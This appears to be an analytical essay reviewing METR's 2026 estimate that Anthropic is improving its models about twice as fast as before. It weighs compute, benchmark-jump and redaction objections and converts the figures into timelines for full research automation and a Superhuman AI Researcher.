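A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed company records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment.

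The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The trend includes unreleased models, which METR dated by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which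 would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those whose results a program or a language model can grade). A speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This fits Sam McCandlish's later statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

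Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are the most important inputs for calculating the crossing time. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

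Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

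### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic also reports that the share of its research work led by Claude rose from about 1% to about 26% within months during 2026.

That is a more direct measure of automation than benchmark scores, but it isn't the share of tasks automated in Davidson's sense. The automated share may be well above 26%, because Claude can write all the code for an experiment that a person leads. But a person may still have to rescue some of the projects that Claude leads, which would lower the share. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement, based on interviews, that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

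The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack emoji polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Some of the extra speed goes into work that people used to skip. One researcher said that colleagues once passed over experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Many of those ideas were presumably less promising.

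### Place the reading on the gap

In the worked case, overall acceleration depends on the share of research that people still do, so a forecaster can work backwards from a measured acceleration to a position on the gap:

1. Take the measured acceleration and subtract what AI didn't cause.
2. Work out how much faster software must be improving, given that compute supplies half of baseline growth.
3. Find the human share at which the formula gives that speed.
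4. Add up the time for the part of the gap that remains.

METR's headline figure is 2, which in the worked case means that research runs three times as fast as at baseline. With k = 1, research reaches that speed when AI has automated 67% of it and 1.7 OOMs of the gap remain. With k = 3, it reaches that speed when AI has automated only 31% and 3.5 OOMs remain. Full automation is about half a year away in both cases, because research accelerates much faster with k = 3, which makes up for the larger remaining gap.

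If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, it alone has raised growth to about 1.7 times baseline. The table covers this figure, the unadjusted one, and the outer values that METR thought possible. Each cell gives the share of research that AI has automated, then the time left until full automation.

| Overall acceleration | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 1, diminishing returns | k = 3, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
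| 1.3 | 38%, 17 months | before the 20% mark | 69%, 11 months | before the 20% mark |
| 1.7 | 58%, 8 months | 25%, 8 months | 88%, 3 months | 41%, 11 months |
| 2 | 67%, 5.5 months | 31%, 6 months | 92%, under 2 months | 55%, 7 months |
| 3 | 80%, 2 months | 42%, 3 months | 96%, 2 weeks | 72%, 2 months |

These times show what the worked case implies for a lab growing at a given speed if all of the case's assumptions hold, so they are not forecasts.

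The column for k = 1 with diminishing returns gives the shortest times, with under two months left at an acceleration of 2, because it uses the most pessimistic assumptions about AI's help. If AI helps weakly and ideas get harder to find, growth doesn't double until AI does 92% of the research, and by then hardly any of the gap is left. Nothing known about Anthropic suggests that AI does 92% of its research, so the sensible conclusion is that k = 1 with diminishing returns is wrong for Anthropic or that the measured acceleration is too high, not that full automation is weeks away.

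A forecaster should therefore check the implied share against other evidence. If Claude's 26% is close to the true automated share, the worked case gives an acceleration of only 1.1 to 1.2 with k = 1. With k = 3, it gives 1.5 with diminishing returns and 1.7 without them. So a 26% share gives an acceleration of 1.7 only in the most favourable version of the calculation, where the lab has unlimited AI labour and improvements never get harder to find. Either AI does considerably more than 26% of the research, or it helps more than the formula allows, or METR's figure for AI's contribution is too high. The redacted evidence would probably help decide between these explanations.

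The k = 3 times are also too short because, near full automation, the formula gives research speeds that nobody has good reason to expect. If research speed is capped at 8 times baseline, the six months left at an acceleration of 2 become eleven, and the seven months with diminishing returns become a little over eight. If growth stayed at twice baseline, the remaining distance with k = 3 would take between 1.1 and 1.7 years.

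The method also assumes that the benchmark index rises in proportion to OOMs of effective compute. That seems reasonable for 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's scores rose in a roughly straight line while effective compute grew exponentially. The assumption could fail if Anthropic got better at training models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Scores would then rise faster than the models' ability to do other tasks, which matters a great deal for the last part of the gap.

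### A labour uplift near 10

Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic had just told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

Cotra infers a labour uplift near 10 from doubled progress, using the same steps as the worked case. The staff's self-reported 12 is surprisingly close, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the polls asked people how much faster they were at their own work, while the model's uplift counts only speed on the work that matters. Estimates from earlier in the year were also much lower. Kwa put Anthropic's labour uplift at about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, which in the worked case makes overall growth about 1.3 times baseline.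 Going from 2.5 to 10 by October means two doublings in roughly five months. That is possible, since the staff had newer internal models by then, but a forecaster who accepts both numbers must also accept that uplift rose very steeply.

According to Cotra, if better AI speeds up the researchers who improve it, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But diminishing returns make faster progress hard to sustain, because AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old pace.

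### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into an acceleration of 1.7 from AI alone. Of the forecasts the project had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave under a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had six weeks earlier published an estimate of at least 1.5.

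All the members of the AI Futures Project now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
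|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the staff's self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

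The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nearly all of the new evidence comes from Anthropic, through METR or its own publications, and four of the methods extrapolate a recent trend. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, all of them are wrong in the same direction.

The February date needs the most care. The group ran its simulation many times with different inputs and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is a standard way to learn from a measurement, and Davidson similarly discarded runs that contradicted the AI of the day. But with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 passes. The runs that pass come from the far tail of the original ranges, where several inputs favour fast feedback at once, so they also have very fast crossings. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and the rest of the measured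 1.7 is error, the group has kept the wrong runs.

When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to match a measured acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the runs that pass both tests gain speed more slowly. They are still working out why their model was wrong and have reached no strong conclusions, so for now the new dates depend more on the measured trend than on the model.

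Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures. If the trend holds, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation is risky because the share has only just risen above zero, and it is hard to predict from the early part of an S-shaped curve how long the upper part will take.

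### How much of it is compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but disputes how much of it comes from AI. The paper starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, experiment compute becomes the scarce input, and a sensible lab buys or reassigns more of it. If the lab also triples its research compute, research goes three times as fast, and the credit splits 55 to 45 between labour and compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, so this split assigns 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour and 36% to the added chips.

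METR's finding about compute doesn't contradict this, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. A lab can keep its training compute growing at the old rate while it moves many more chips to experiments.

AI still caused the extra spending, since the lab would have had less reason to buy research compute if its researchers hadn't become faster. But the distinction between better AI and more spending matters for the crossing time. AI's abilities can keep improving for as long as the feedback runs, whereas a lab can move chips from its customers to its researchers only until it has none left to move. After that, its research compute grows only as fast as its total supply.

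Tadepalli's argument also makes the measured acceleration easier to believe. If research compute triples along with labour uplift, the worked case needs an uplift of 3 instead of 9 to reach an acceleration of 2. If AI's labour accounts for 44% of a 0.9 increase in acceleration, it contributes an acceleration of about 1.4. That is close to what the worked case gives for k = 3 with diminishing returns when AI does about a quarter of the tasks.

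The weak point is Tadepalli's assumption that Anthropic could raise its research compute as fast as AI raised its researchers' productivity. Rental prices for chips rose sharply in early 2026, so extra compute probably cost more than the compute Anthropic already had. Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic added, but if it was less than Tadepalli assumes, AI accounts for more of the acceleration.

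### A one-time jump

Sceptics think Anthropic's scores rose for reasons that won't repeat. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, so each lab has sped up once. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should need a different explanation.

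METR's own view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 supports this reading. So does Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. But late reasoning training can't explain why the loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in early 2026, because that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. The faster fall could still have another one-time cause, such as a much larger training run.

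If Claude Mythos Preview was simply much larger than earlier Claude models, it gave Anthropic's scores a one-time increase. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that later models may improve more slowly as compute returns to its trend, though perhaps still faster than before. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for the benchmarks it runs itself, so that its internal scores overstate the gain. The writer Ramez Naam pursued this doubt by using a Claude model to rescale Mythos Preview's score for comparison with others. Checking the score is sensible, but using one model to rescale another's score gives only weak evidence about the size of the jump.

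METR's data rule out a jump with no change of pace. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step at Mythos, but the unreleased models score too high for a single step to explain. A jump and a smaller change of pace remain possible together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with an AI coding tool and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after staff got the model, to give them time to learn to use it, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the pace is now about twice the old one but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

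The refits rely on a handful of models with large error bars, and someone who tries several lines will usually find one that fits. But the refits show how much METR's 1.9 depends on the shape of the line. In the worked case with k = 3, an acceleration of 1.5 puts Anthropic at the start of the gap, with ten months to 1.6 years left.

### Where discoveries have sped up

If AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, public records of algorithmic progress might show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes of pace in many such records and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 disclosed vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those. Mathematics had accelerated somewhat, though METR found that harder to measure.

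Optimisation had not clearly accelerated. METR followed seven long-running records, including a competition to train a small language model, nanoGPT, to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible. AI produced five of the improvements in that competition, but together they made up a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by its usual 50 or so rating points a year. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, but that was not an outstanding gain for that contest.

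The nanoGPT evidence matters for the calculation because nanoGPT measures something very close to what "software" means in effective compute. METR gives several reasons why progress there might lag behind progress inside the labs. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to speed up small training runs. Labs also have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much one of its public models helps with building frontier language models. Secrecy and restricted models would hide progress in algorithms but not vulnerabilities, which is the pattern METR found. Even so, a labour uplift of 10 inside Anthropic would be easier to believe if outsiders using strong public models had visibly achieved some fraction of it.

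### What each reading predicts

If the feedback works as in the worked case with k = 3, growth in effective compute keeps speeding up after it reaches twice baseline. Three months later, it would be 2.5 times baseline with diminishing returns and 3.2 times baseline without them. METR's estimate is for October 2026, so Anthropic's scores would have to start rising faster again in early 2027. Cotra's compounding predicts this kind of acceleration, driven by a labour uplift well above 10.

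Measuring the share of research that Claude leads would test the AI Futures Project's dates before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. In the worked case, effective compute grows by 2 OOMs a year and the automated share rises by 40 percentage points a year, so it goes from 26% to 50% in about seven months. Todd's trend is similar. If Claude's share is still near a quarter next summer, most of the 2027 dates are probably wrong.

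If Tadepalli is right, labs' research compute should be growing roughly as fast as their researchers' productivity, and progress should slow when a lab can't spare any more chips. Labs with good AI but few chips should also gain much less than Anthropic has. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have been a useful check.

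If Anthropic merely adopted reasoning training late, progress should follow a straight line at the new, steeper slope, with no second bend until somebody finds another new method. If Mythos was a one-time jump, the next few models should fall below the recent trend. If Anthropic optimises more heavily for the benchmarks it runs itself, independent tests should show smaller gains than its own. METR's discovery records should start to bend if the labs' methods spread or if the public gets models without the restrictions. The records should stay flat if AI isn't much help with algorithms.

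Another quarter of scores won't be enough to tell a steady doubling from a growth rate of 2.5 times baseline, since METR's interval was still 1.5 to 2.8 after a full year. The measurements are also getting worse. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models already getting most of the questions right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A saturated index flattens even when models keep improving, so flatter scores in 2027 would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. Another upward bend would be strong evidence against them.
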